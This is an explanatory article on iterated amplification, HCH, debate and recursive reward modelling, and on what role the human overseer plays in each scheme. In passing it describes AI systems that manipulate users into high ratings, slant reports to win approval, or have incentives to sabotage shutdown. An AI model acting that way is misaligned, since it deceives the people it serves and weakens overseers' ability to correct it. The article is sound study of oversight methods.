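# What the human is in iterated amplification and other recursive oversight schemes

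## How iterated amplification works and where the human comes in

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that are too hard for any person to do or to check. A person answers difficult questions with the help of copies of a model, and a new model learns to give the answers they reach together. The person then repeats the process with the help of the new, better model. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed the idea in a series of essays, and *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned it into a training algorithm. Many writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA.

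A learning system needs a training signal that marks one answer as better than another. In a board game, the rules supply it. For labelling photographs or driving a car, a person can supply it by showing the right behaviour or scoring what the machine does. But iterated amplification is meant for tasks that Christiano and colleagues call "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the situation to tell whether a machine has done them well.

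Developers could get around this by waiting for results, but comparing how well two transit systems serve a city may take ten years per data point. They could instead train on a convenient substitute, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a system that optimizes hard for that number may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification keeps the person as the source of the training signal and gives her help that improves as the model does.

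### One round of the loop

Call the person H and the current model M. H receives a question Q that she can't answer well on her own. She writes a smaller question that would help, M answers it, she reads the answer and writes another, and after a fixed number of these she writes her answer to Q. Splitting a question into subquestions whose answers can be combined in this way is called decomposition. (Ought, a research non-profit, studied the same practice among people as "factored cognition", which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as a human dividing a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time.)

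The amplified system consists of H and the copies of M she works with. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes it as Amp(M), meaning the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to M. Christiano and colleagues write it as Amplify^H(X), where X is the model, which includes the human in the notation as Amp(M) does not.

Amp(M) is slow and expensive because every answer takes a person's time and several calls to the model. In distillation, the developers therefore collect many questions with their amplified answers and train a new model to produce each answer directly from its question. The new model is trained without the subquestions, so it may reach the answer in a quite different way. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than solving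 it whole.

Distillation usually loses some of the amplified system's ability. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer that includes Christiano's own comments, describes a system of ability X that gains a from amplification and loses d in distillation. The result is X + a − d, so a round is worth running only if a is larger than d. Developers can train the new model by imitation, or they can have the overseer score what it does and train it to earn her approval. In one of his comments, Christiano says he prefers the second approach. The overseer here is H together with any assistants she may call on at that step. Christiano explains that H could not do the job alone because an unaided human would not understand what the AI was doing at all.

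The round then repeats. If M₀ is the starting model, M₁ learns from Amp(M₀), M₂ learns from Amp(M₁), and so on. In the basic scheme, the same H stays inside Amp in every round while her assistants improve, although some informal accounts describe the amplified system as "taking over" from the human. At first the assistants are useless. An untrained model answers at random, so H ignores it, and the model first learns to copy the simple answers she can give without help.

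(Separate rounds make the scheme easier to explain. Christiano and colleagues ran the collecting of answers and the training of the model side by side, so that the model was always chasing a target slightly ahead of it.)

### A contract in two rounds

Suppose a small bakery wants to know whether a supply contract is fair to it. The contract has six sections with several clauses in each. H is a careful person who can read one clause and say what it does, but she has only a few minutes per question, which isn't enough to read the whole contract. Assume that M₀ has already learned from her unaided answers to handle questions about a single clause.

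In round one H receives the question "Are the termination terms fair to the bakery?" She asks M₀ four factual questions about the terms. M₀ answers that the bakery must give ninety days' notice, that the supplier must give ten, that the bakery pays a fee of three months of orders if it leaves early, and that it owes this fee even if the supplier has stopped delivering. H judges fairness herself by combining these answers. She writes that the terms are lopsided, chiefly because the bakery must pay to leave a supplier that has stopped delivering. She does the same for sections on price, delivery and liability, in this contract and many others, and the developers train M₁ on the results so that it can judge a section in one step.

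In round two, the question is "Is this contract fair to the bakery?" H asks M₁ about each of the six sections. M₁ answers that the termination terms are lopsided, that the price terms are generous because the supplier can't raise prices for three years, and that the other four sections are ordinary. H weighs these answers and decides that three years of fixed prices don't quite make up for a costly exit. She writes that the contract would be fair if the termination fee were waived whenever the supplier failed to deliver. The developers train M₂ on answers like this one, and M₂ can then return a verdict on a whole contract.

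In the second round H read six short answers and no clauses. If people had done all the work, they would have answered twenty-four questions about clauses, six about sections and one about the whole, for a total of thirty-one human tasks. In general, if H asks k subquestions each time, then after n rounds the model stands in for a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ human tasks. With ten subquestions and six rounds, that is 1,111,111 tasks. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they describe the end product, if all goes well, as an approximation to an exponentially large team of copies of H. Any real person still does only one small task at a time, and after training the bakery can ask the model its question directly, without H.

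The scheme handles long documents in a similar way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and a short question about its largest risks. H can look at small parts as she needs them instead of reading the whole document, and she hopes to split the question until the pieces depend on isolated facts. Later versions of the scheme differ on whether she should see even that much of the raw text.

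Christiano and colleagues argue that decomposition only has to help a little. If a team of ten copies does 10 percent better than a single copy, the next model still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, and they avoid the office politics that slows human teams. The argument does require that splitting a question helps at least slightly on every kind of question that matters, which their paper supports with examples and the record of human organisations. According to Hubinger, this would fail if some hard problems can be solved only by a flash of insight that a tree of people working on pieces can't reproduce. The trained system would then be too weak for those problems, however many rounds it went through.

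### What only the human supplies

The loop resembles the training of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. In the amplification step, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations of a game, which makes it play better than its network could alone. In the distillation step, the network learns to predict the results of the search, and the improved network makes the next search better. But the rules of the game determine whether AlphaZero won, while iterated amplification has no outside score, a difference Christiano and colleagues stress. Its objective is defined only by how H coordinates the copies, and above all by how she turns subanswers into an answer.

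Nobody gave the model a definition of "fair" in the bakery's case, so M₁ and M₂ learn one from which questions H asks and how she weighs the answers. If she had never thought to ask whether the fee applies after a failed delivery, M₁ would have learned to judge termination terms without considering that. Another careful reader with the same six reports might have decided that fixed prices mattered more, and M₂ would have learned that reader's view instead. The transit example in Christiano and colleagues' paper works the same way. H can ask what each design will cost, whom it will serve and what could go wrong, but somebody still has to decide which risks the city should accept and how to weigh one benefit against another. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn such value judgements along with the skill.

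The model may eventually do some of this work. Once it is good enough, H can ask a copy to suggest useful subquestions or help with the weighing.

Christiano wants each round to preserve a disposition towards the people in charge, which he calls "corrigibility", but he does not expect it to copy H's values exactly. In his *Corrigibility* (2017), a corrigible system helps its users find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. He uses the word as broadly as he can. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility more narrowly, as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is narrower still and concentrates on shutdown. It calls finding goals that give an AI no incentive to ignore or sabotage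 a request to switch off an open problem. Amplification depends on the broad sense. A model's values may drift a little over the rounds, and Christiano argues that a corrigible system will try to notice and correct the drift, as long as the drift has not already destroyed its corrigibility.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Iterated amplification is one of a family of methods, now called scalable oversight, that let people keep supervising AI systems whose work has become too hard for a person to assess unaided. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, describes IDA's purpose in nearly the same terms and presents the loop as a way to produce better training signals for tasks that are hard to evaluate directly. Two other scalable oversight methods are often discussed alongside iterated amplification, and the human's role is somewhat different in each.

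In debate, the human is a judge. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. Afterwards, a person decides which model gave the most useful true information. She doesn't have to think of subquestions. If one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, the judge may prefer Bali until the first model points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second may then reply that an expedited passport takes two weeks. She has to rule on the point where the argument ends. Because human time is expensive, a model that predicts her rulings could make most of them during training. As in amplification, the person takes part in training, and a user of the finished system can take a model's opening answer and skip the debate.

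In recursive reward modelling, the human is an evaluator with AI assistants. In ordinary reward modelling, a person scores a system's results, a second model learns to predict her scores, and the system is trained to get high predicted scores. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applies this in stages, so that the agent trained at one stage helps the user evaluate the agent at the next. To train an agent to write novels, for example, she might have assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and then use their reports to score the book. She also decides how to divide up the evaluation, and her division has to cover everything, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. With each stage she does a smaller share of the work and trusts the assistants with more of the detail.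 Leike and colleagues regard the scheme as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. It assumes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) repeats this condition when it describes the scheme as a way to extend oversight to more powerful systems.

### The letter H

The loop runs with any H that can accept a question, ask smaller ones and return an answer. Nothing in the notation Amp(M) requires H to be wise, honest or even a person. But Hubinger writes that the alignment of the system that imitative amplification approaches in the limit is likely to depend heavily on which humans take part and what policy they follow. Leike and colleagues assume a single agent and a single user, and leave the question of whose preferences an agent should follow outside the scope of their paper.

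Authors have filled in the letter in different ways:

- H is one thoughtful person, and the assistants below her are, ideally, perfect copies of herself with assistants of their own (an arrangement known as HCH, for "humans consulting HCH").
- H is an organisation, in which many people work short shifts and hand on notes and tools.
- H is a worker who sees only a fragment of the problem, small enough to leave little room for anything that could mislead or corrupt her.
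- H is a written rulebook, and whoever sits in the chair carries out its instructions.
- H is a model that has learned to act as one of these would, or, as in the 2018 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a hand-coded algorithm that such a model learns to copy.

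## The human as one person with unlimited copies of herself

Suppose the woman who reads contracts for the bakery could put her questions to a perfect copy of herself instead of a half-trained model, and the copy could ask copies of her own. Christiano named this arrangement HCH. His *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, defines it with a person called Hugh and a question-answering machine. Given a question Q, the machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer Q if he had access to that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

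Nobody can build this. It would take infinitely many copies of one person, and as Rafael Harth points out in a comment on the post, time would have to stop for each of them while the copies below worked. HCH is the ideal that iterated amplification aims at: if distillation lost nothing, the tree of human tasks would come closer to it with every round. In the original version, the copies only receive questions and return answers. (People now call this weak HCH, because Christiano later described a strong HCH whose members also share messages and memory.)

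### Considered judgment

The idea appeared before the acronym, in Christiano's essay *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he looked for a way to define the "right" answer to a question so that a machine could aim at it. A person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. She may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. She also has an oracle that immediately answers any other question Q′ with her considered judgment, meaning what she would have written after spending the same few days on Q′ with the same oracle.

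She needs the oracle because hard questions depend on other questions. How long a flight will take depends on the weather, the congestion at the destination and the competence of the crew, which depends on each member, and so on. She would like the right answer to every related question before she answers the original one.

Call the oracle J. It is a function that takes a question and returns an answer, both of them computer files of at most a gigabyte. Write R[J] for the function that the person computes when she has J to help her. J reflects her considered judgment if

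J = R[J],

so that another few days of thought, with J's help, would leave every answer as it was. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium.

Such a J always exists, provided that it may answer at random. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Roughly, any continuous way of moving the points of a solid shape around inside itself leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point is a complete table of how likely the oracle is to give each answer to each question. Randomness is needed if, for example, a person puts every yes-or-no question to the oracle and then writes the opposite of the reply. No fixed reply is consistent, because she always reverses it. But if the oracle says "yes" with probability p, she says "yes" with probability 1 − p. These are equal when p = ½, so an oracle that answers by flipping a fair coin meets the condition.

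A sensible person can do much better. If she is asked whether white can win from some position in chess, she asks the oracle, for each of white's possible moves, whether white wins from the resulting position with black to play. At checkmate she can see the result. If she takes care over draws and repeated positions, her judgment about the whole game is perfect, although she never looks more than one move ahead. She can search for the best plan to reach the moon in a similar way. She divides all possible plans into two groups, asks the oracle for the best plan in each, and then only has to recognise which of the two is better.

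Christiano admits that a four-year-old could not make good use of such an oracle. The child's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than their first reaction, and they would still play terrible chess. An adult with only a few seconds per question would fail too. He thinks that adults with a few days are different, because they know to ask "How should I approach this question?" and have time to take in the reply. He is claiming that these adults have universality, the property that enough copies of a limited reasoner, suitably organised, can work out anything that a more capable reasoner could. If they lack it, the child's failure is strong evidence that adults would get the wrong answer too, though Christiano still expects their considered judgment to be much wiser than they are.

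### Versions that someone could build

The essay also contains an early form of distillation. A powerful predictor reads a log of questions and answers, and J(Q) is its prediction of the answer that would follow if Q came next in the log. 99% of the time, the machine only returns this prediction. The other 1% of the time, it also gives the person a training question, which she answers with the predictor's help, and her answer is added to the log. If the predictions are perfect, the predictor gives the same answers that she would give with its help, which is the condition J = R[J].

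The training questions can't be random files, because almost all random files are gibberish. A predictor could get 99.999 percent of them right and fail on every question anyone would want to ask. Christiano's solution is to have the predictor also predict which questions will come up while the system is in use, and to draw the training questions from those predictions.

*Humans Consulting HCH* gives three variants of the ideal that replace the perfect copies with something that could exist:

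- HCHᴾ uses a prediction algorithm P. It is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- Max-HCHᴬ uses a reinforcement learning algorithm A, which learns to produce whatever scores highly. It is A's output when A tries to maximise the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ uses a prediction market. It is the market's forecast of what a human will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ.

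In all three, the person consults the system that is trying to predict or please her. Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is therefore "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH's verdict on the bakery's contract, P would have to estimate what a tree of perfect copies would say. In HCHᴾ, it estimates what one person would say after reading P's own answers, including the wrong ones. He expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but it is easier to implement.

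Another version of the post draws the same contrast for max-HCH. If A maximised the score that HCH itself would assign, the judge would be a person whose helpers were all perfect copies of her. Christiano thinks this is much more likely to produce good actions. In max-HCH, her helpers are outputs of A, which A has also chosen to score well. For example, a report on a contract's termination terms might play down an awkward clause because readers like a clear report, and she would then rely on that report when she scored the verdict on the whole contract. However, developers can't train A on HCH's scores, because they can't get one for even a single output. They can get a score from a real person who has A's help.

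None of these systems can be more capable than the predictor, learner or traders inside it. Christiano guesses that max-HCH can probably match the ability of its learner, but that the other two probably can't match the ability of their predictor or traders. He is equally unsure whether any of them would keep reflecting the person's judgment. HCH is attractive as an ideal because every helper is the person herself, which isn't true of any of the buildable versions.

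### Does a tree of copies think like one person?

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. Some researchers later described it more loosely as what a person would conclude if she could think for a very long time.

House-hunting is the usual example. Suppose a buyer would consider 300 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods, and cares about 30 features of each neighbourhood, such as safety, price and whether she can walk to the shops. If each feature takes an hour to check, she would need 270,000 hours alone, or about 135 years of full-time work. With enough copies of herself, each copy can check one feature of one neighbourhood in an hour. Another 9,000 copies each read the thirty reports on one neighbourhood and form a view of it, and fourteen rounds of pairwise comparison then leave a winner. She seems to get the benefit of 135 years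 of work without any copy spending more than an afternoon.

Critics reply that nothing makes HCH structurally similar to one person thinking for a long time. Nobody in HCH thinks for long. It is more like an infinite bureaucracy in which each official handles a small file and sends it back up. A home buyer who spent years looking would change as she went. At the fortieth neighbourhood she might find that she can't bear traffic noise, and reconsider the ones she had liked. She would also remember things about the earlier streets that she had never put into words, whereas a copy can pass on only what she writes down. The copies can partly make up for this by putting long notes into their questions and answers, but reading the notes takes time. HCH also amplifies one person as she is at one moment, and has no step in which she gets better at answering questions.

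Defenders concede most of this and say they were speaking loosely. They say the safety argument depends on the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. Their test case is a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract but knows no law. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ copies of her (about 10³⁰) could draft a contract as well as an owner who had also trained as a lawyer.

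This weaker claim is easier to defend and can be tested on a small scale, but it covers only ability, while the original also covered values. People generally presume that a conclusion someone reaches after years of thought is her own. That presumption doesn't extend to a tree of copies just because it matches an expert's skill. The tree could draft an expert contract that its owner would not have chosen on reflection, so someone has to show separately that it wouldn't.

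*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan* questions even the claim about ability, using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden insights he couldn't explain. The post accepts that people who spell out their reasoning step by step can check his results, since later mathematicians have verified most of them. But it doubts that such people could have found the results, and therefore that HCH could keep up with an AI theorem-prover that worked as he did.

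One reply is that the legend exaggerates Ramanujan's intuition. Ramanujan once said that the minute he heard a puzzle, he knew the answer was a continued fraction. According to a commenter, the puzzle reduces to a standard equation that an experienced mathematician could recognise within a minute, and its link to continued fractions is textbook material. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks from before Ramanujan went to Cambridge, says Ramanujan had already written down his famous remark about the taxi number 1729 (the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways) in that period. Another commenter thinks that HCH could reproduce the theorem-prover's reasoning by working out how the program does it, but that this might take far more computation than running the program. In that case HCH could match Ramanujan in principle and still be useless as a target for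 a system that has to compete with other AI.

### More than one solution

Suppose a lazy person passes each question straight to the oracle and copies out the reply. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability p, so does she, and the consistency condition becomes p = p. Every oracle satisfies this, including one that returns nonsense, whereas exactly one oracle was consistent for the perverse person who always contradicts hers.

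In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised the general problem that the definition probably has many fixed points, some of which may be weird. For example, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, or it might be convinced that God exists and that the proof can't be communicated. Since developers would only approximate HCH, cousin_it asked whether the approximation would find the right fixed point.

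Christiano had already described something like the first case in *Implementing our considered judgment*, as a virus V, a text that makes its reader answer every question with V. He thought this unlikely, because a person can answer some questions directly and would hardly respond to those with a complicated virus, and because perhaps no text has that power over anyone. He found it more plausible that someone who searches through every possible argument may find one that is persuasive without being true, and that its effects could spread through the network of related questions.

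He granted cousin_it's point. A description of the human doesn't pick out a single HCH unless the questions are well-founded, meaning that every chain of them ends in a question that somebody answers without help. He wrote that if there is a bad solution, people have to do the work of ruling it out, and that he wouldn't count on a training method "magically finding the answer".

Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the chain could ever end, since if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, so does every simulated Hugh. Vaniver replied that this is a problem only if Hugh passes the question on unchanged. Hugh should answer what he can and break up the rest. For example, he might see that three lemmas would settle a conjecture and ask for a proof of each. The copy who gets the first lemma may need three smaller ones, and eventually a copy writes out a proof. Each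 question can include a record of the questions that led to it, so that a copy notices when he is going in circles, and he can always report that he made no progress. Copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times, which is wasteful but harmless. Kennaway objected that the result is at best what Hugh would have worked out unaided, only faster. That speed is the benefit when a problem would take Hugh a million years on his own.

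Limiting the depth removes the ambiguity. Let H₀ be the person answering alone, and let Hₙ be the same person with access to Hₙ₋₁. Each Hₙ then behaves in one definite way, apart from chance. A virus that existed only because each copy caught it from another could never start, because H₀ would have to write it unprompted.

But the limit doesn't guarantee a good answer. With the perverse person, if H₀ says "yes" then H₁ says "no" and H₂ says "yes", so the answer depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even, and a deeper tree is no better than a shallow one. The lazy person's tree returns whatever the bottom copy said. And if a copy in the middle of the tree encounters a persuasive falsehood, she can still pass it up the tree.

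The limit also restricts what the tree can do. cousin_it proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person gets a day of thought and ten questions, and asked what the hardest problem it could solve was. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of thought. Christiano's rough guess was that it could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass on references to material without copying it out. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus, so it is hard to picture what the people near the top would be doing.

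Iterated amplification has a built-in depth limit if the developers keep the training rounds separate, with M₀ at the bottom. When they train continuously, as Christiano and colleagues did, the model helps produce the answers it learns from. The result then again depends on whether the questions are well-founded.

### Three uses of HCH

People use HCH for three different purposes, and they often talk past one another as a result.

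Some treat HCH as a philosophical abstraction, a precise replacement for the vague idea of enlightened judgment. The test is then how well it matches intuitions about good judgment. One such intuition is that an enlightened view shouldn't change without new information, which the condition J = R[J] captures well. Another is that an enlightened answer should address the question asked. HCH may do badly on this one, because an altruistic person who gets a trivial question, and who expects people to act on whatever she writes, might decide to describe a cure for a cancer instead. If HCH matches these intuitions well overall, that supports the claim that a system which matched HCH would do what its user wants on reflection, but it gives no reason to think anyone could build such a system.

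HCH also serves as an intermediary alignment scheme, between a statement of the goal and a training method. Coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, describes a result but no procedure for reaching it, whereas HCH describes a procedure that iterated amplification and debate can approximate. Researchers who use HCH this way assume it is good and study how closely a real system could follow it and what that would require. They can therefore claim only that if HCH is safe and the trained system is close enough to it, the trained system is safe too. Ought's experiments on dividing tasks among people are part of this work. They provide evidence about how much a tree of people can get done, but not about whether HCH is safe.

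Finally, theorists study HCH as a model of computation. They replace the person with a well-defined part, such as any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and ask which problems a tree of such parts can solve. This lets them prove results about HCH and compare it with other formal models, such as logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power should revise its beliefs. A logical inductor provably treats its future beliefs as more reliable than its present ones, while HCH has no similar guarantee. Such results can establish how powerful the tree is but not that it is safe, because the theorists have removed the person whose values and caution were supposed to make it safe.

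The popular argument that HCH is safe because it is just a good person thinking harder works only if the philosophical abstraction succeeds. Neither a proof about computation nor a successful experiment in dividing up work can substitute for that.

### One person's prudence

If H is one person, the safeguards are her habits. *Implementing our considered judgment* lists several that Christiano would rely on. Before each step, she can ask whether it might introduce an error. She can repeat a comparison in a different way to see whether the results agree. Before she reads an answer, she can ask whether reading it might lead her to make a mistake. She can also go very slowly, spreading the work over more questions. Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, where success depends on whether the checks remove errors faster than they add them. He believes a careful person's checks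 would do this.

However, the same person carries out every check. If three independent reviewers each miss a bad clause one time in ten, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if one reader misses it because she has never heard of that kind of clause, two more copies of her add nothing. Rewording the question for each copy helps with slips of attention, but much less with problems she doesn't know to look for.

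Christiano's hopes for the buildable versions depend on a human who is "suitably prudent and wise", and he sees a conflict even then. If the human refuses to read any argument that is longer than a page or seems designed to move her, she and all her copies are harder to mislead. But they also never read the long proof or the strange but correct proposal, so no part of the tree can use them. Christiano concludes that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. Developers under pressure to match a rival's system would have a reason to choose a less guarded person. He considers it an open question whether a system built on a prudent person can be both safe and capable enough.

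## The human as an organisation with short shifts, notes and tools

Real people, unlike perfect copies, take time to reply, get tired and cannot be duplicated. Running the tree with them therefore means turning "the human" into a procedure that specifies who does the work, what they read, how long they have and what they leave for the next person. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* surveys the options, most of which come from Christiano. In it, H is a worker who has 15 minutes for one short task, and the goal is a procedure f(x, n) that takes a task x, calls on such workers at most n times and returns a solution. The sample tasks, none of which fits into 15 minutes, include reading a book and explaining why someone in it acted as they did, deciding how to invest $100,000 for the most social good, and writing a paper that substantially advances research on language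 processing.

### From one call to a tree

With a single call, f(x, n) = H(x), and the system can do only what one person can do in a quarter of an hour. The simplest improvement is a relay. With three calls it looks like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The innermost worker goes first. She sees the task, learns that two more people will follow her, and writes down her progress. The second worker continues from those notes, and the third uses the notes to write the answer. A long enough relay can provide any amount of time for thinking, sketching and revising, but each worker has to read the notes within her own fifteen-minute shift. If reading takes ten minutes, she has five left to add anything, and if it takes all fifteen, the relay stops making progress.

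Relay workers also have to wait for one another. Recursion removes the wait by letting each worker call on others, who can call on others in turn. (With no limit on the number of calls, this is HCH.) Ought's example is the product 351 × 5,019, which splits into easier pieces:

351 × 5,019 = (300 × 5,019) + (50 × 5,019) + (1 × 5,019)

The worker at the top has a workspace, which is a page for the question, her subquestions and their answers, and eventually her reply. To work out 351 × 5,019, she first asks for 300 × 5,019, and a helper with his own workspace returns 1,505,700. She then asks for 50 × 5,019 and gets 250,950. She fills in the remaining 1 × 5,019 herself. She asks another helper to add the three numbers and copies his answer, 1,761,669, into her reply.

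Ought wants to guarantee that some finite amount of work will reach any quality of answer the system can achieve, so it limits the tree by giving each workspace a budget of calls. Suppose the top worker has ten. She lets the helper on 300 × 5,019 use up to four. He asks someone for 3 × 5,019, appends two zeros to the reply, and reports that the question used two calls, his own and his helper's, which leaves her with eight. The helper on 50 × 5,019 answers without help, which leaves seven, and the call for the addition leaves six.

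A budget also stops lazy workers from passing a question on unchanged forever. Each worker who does this has fewer calls to hand down than she received, so eventually someone must answer the question or admit that she can't.

### Workers who cannot be paused

In the arithmetic example, the helpers' answers seem to arrive instantly. Real helpers take time, and if the top worker's 15 minutes include the time she spends waiting, the whole tree has to finish within them, which would defeat the purpose of having a tree.

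Her employer could stop the clock while she waits for the answers, but she would go on thinking, perhaps for a day instead of a quarter of an hour. Or she could write a simple program to combine the answers when they arrive, and end her shift. This works for multiplication, because the program only has to add. But the woman reading the bakery's contract would have to decide how to weigh six reports before seeing any of them, and she could hardly have planned for generous prices alongside a ruinous exit fee.

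Ought prefers to let different people take over the same workspace. One worker handles it up to the first subquestion. When the answer comes back, another worker reads the workspace and carries on to the next subquestion, and so on. H then consists of the workspace and whoever is reading it, so H can include several people in turn even during a single question.

The relay loses whatever a worker had in mind and didn't write down. Perhaps the bakery's reader asked about the exit fee because the notice periods had made her suspicious of the supplier. Her successor sees the question and the answer but not the suspicion, and may treat the fee as one more fact. Ought thinks the loss is probably acceptable if workers can leave notes. Whether it is depends on how much of her judgement a worker can put into notes in a few minutes. Researchers have since run trials with real workers.

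The same substitution makes follow-up questions possible. Suppose a worker has asked a helper for the size of an American football field and then wants to ask, "What about a soccer field?" Ideally she would return to the same helper, in the state of mind he was in just after his first answer. She could also return to that point several times and ask a different question each time. Nobody can save and restore a person's state of mind, so a new worker instead reads the earlier exchange, including the steps that led to the first answer, and replies as if he had taken part in it. This written record is probably enough for a question about football fields, but it would be less adequate if the first helper had spent his shift getting a feel for a difficult manuscript.

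The gap widens if workers may overwrite parts of the page, because a single person would remember what she had crossed out, but later workers see only the latest version. Ought's response is to stop pretending that one person is acting throughout. Each worker could get 15 minutes to make one change to a workspace.

### Data that nobody reads whole

So far every message has to be short enough for someone to read. A request to sort a million names would fail at the first step because the list is too long for the first worker to read. Ought solves this with pointers, labels that stand for pieces of data. If a worker puts brackets around the numbers in "What is [300] × [5,019]?", her helper receives "What is #1 × #2?" He can open #2 and find 5,019, or pass it on unopened. He could also ask someone else whether #1 equals 1 and, if it does, return #2 without knowing its value.

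A whole book can travel this way. The first pointer opens on a sentence and a second pointer, which opens on the next sentence and a third pointer, so a worker can read as far as she needs and delegate the rest. Pointers also save labour. If a worker chose her action without opening #2, then the same action is right whatever #2 contains, and the system can store her response and reuse it. Ought notes that a group could learn the general method for finding the length of a list in this way. (A further scheme, meta-execution, hides even a worker's own question behind pointers as a defence against harmful text.)

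The data behind a pointer never change, so each worker's job is simple. She should return whatever is most helpful to the person who called on her. If she could alter a document that people elsewhere in the tree were using, she would also have to consider the needs of colleagues she knows nothing about.

Workers can also use tools, such as a notebook that runs code or a virtual computer, as long as the part a worker sees at any moment stays within a fixed size. Looking something up in Wikipedia is easy, since the article will hardly change while the group is working. A conversation with a customer is harder, because forty workers who each write to her will interfere with one another. Ought suggests a pointer to the customer that nobody can copy, so that only one worker holds it at a time. Alternatively, the group could add each of her replies to the data and rerun the computation.

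### Weak and strong HCH

Two idealised versions of HCH differ in how many of these features they allow. In weak HCH, questions go down the tree, answers come back up, and each helper disappears after replying. In strong HCH, members can also message one another directly, return to helpers they have already consulted, and keep material in a shared memory that remains after they are gone. Follow-up messages are a feature of strong HCH, and pointers are one way to provide its shared memory. In his later work, Christiano uses "HCH" to mean the strong version, although many readers assume he means the weak one.

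*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) examines how much difference this makes. It replaces the person, called H, with a fast algorithm, assumes that the model has learned its task perfectly, and asks which problems the whole system can solve. In the proofs, H simulates a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules such as "in state 7, if the symbol is 1, write 0, move left and go to state 3". A Turing machine can compute anything that an ordinary program can. Each copy of H carries out one step and passes the result on as a new question.

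In the weak version, H has to write the whole tape into that question, so the tape can't be longer than one worker can write. Hubinger concluded that weak HCH can solve at least the problems in PSPACE, which can be solved with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

He soon raised the estimate in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. In its proof, a worker who wants to know what the machine did at step 5,000 asks helpers about step 4,999, including the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the symbols on either side. Her helpers ask about step 4,998, and so on back to the beginning, so nobody has to pass the tape along. The tree repeats the same work an enormous number of times, but the questions stay short because even the number one trillion has only thirteen digits. Weak HCH therefore reaches EXP, a class of problems that may need exponentially many steps.

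Strong HCH doesn't need the trick. H receives one pointer to the tape on the left of the head and another to the tape on the right. She opens the nearest symbol, applies the rule and passes on updated pointers. This takes her the same time whether the tape has ten symbols or a billion. Strong HCH can run any computation that is certain to finish.

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that physical machines probably can't solve problems this hard in general, so safety arguments about perfectly trained models might not apply to any model trained in practice. Another commenter replied that it is still worth knowing what would happen at the optimum, and that the fast algorithm is only an analogy for a person. People can solve small cases of problems that become intractable at scale, but they can't multiply a trillion numbers, which counts as easy in the theory.

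The proof also shows how little the group's members have to understand. A worker who writes 0 and moves left doesn't know whether the tape holds a payroll or the design of a weapon. If she follows the table, her kindness and prudence don't affect the result, because whoever chose the program has already determined it. Some people worry that copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could never design a rocket. A common reply is that what the group learns builds up in its shared memory, and its members serve the group much as ants serve a colony. That may explain how the group could design a rocket, but the safety case for HCH rested on a sensible person who understands what she is doing.

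Lasting helpers create another difficulty. Once the assistant is more capable than H, she could give it the whole question and keep telling it to continue. Nobody would then be splitting up the question, and H would only be asking for more. She could be told not to do this, but then the group would lose some of the ability that strong HCH was supposed to add.

### Can enough ordinary people work out anything?

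The universality claim is about whether a group can work out which program to run and whether to believe the result, which takes more than the ability to run every program. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but people fundamentally can't understand it. He believes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has a form of universality he calls ascription universality.

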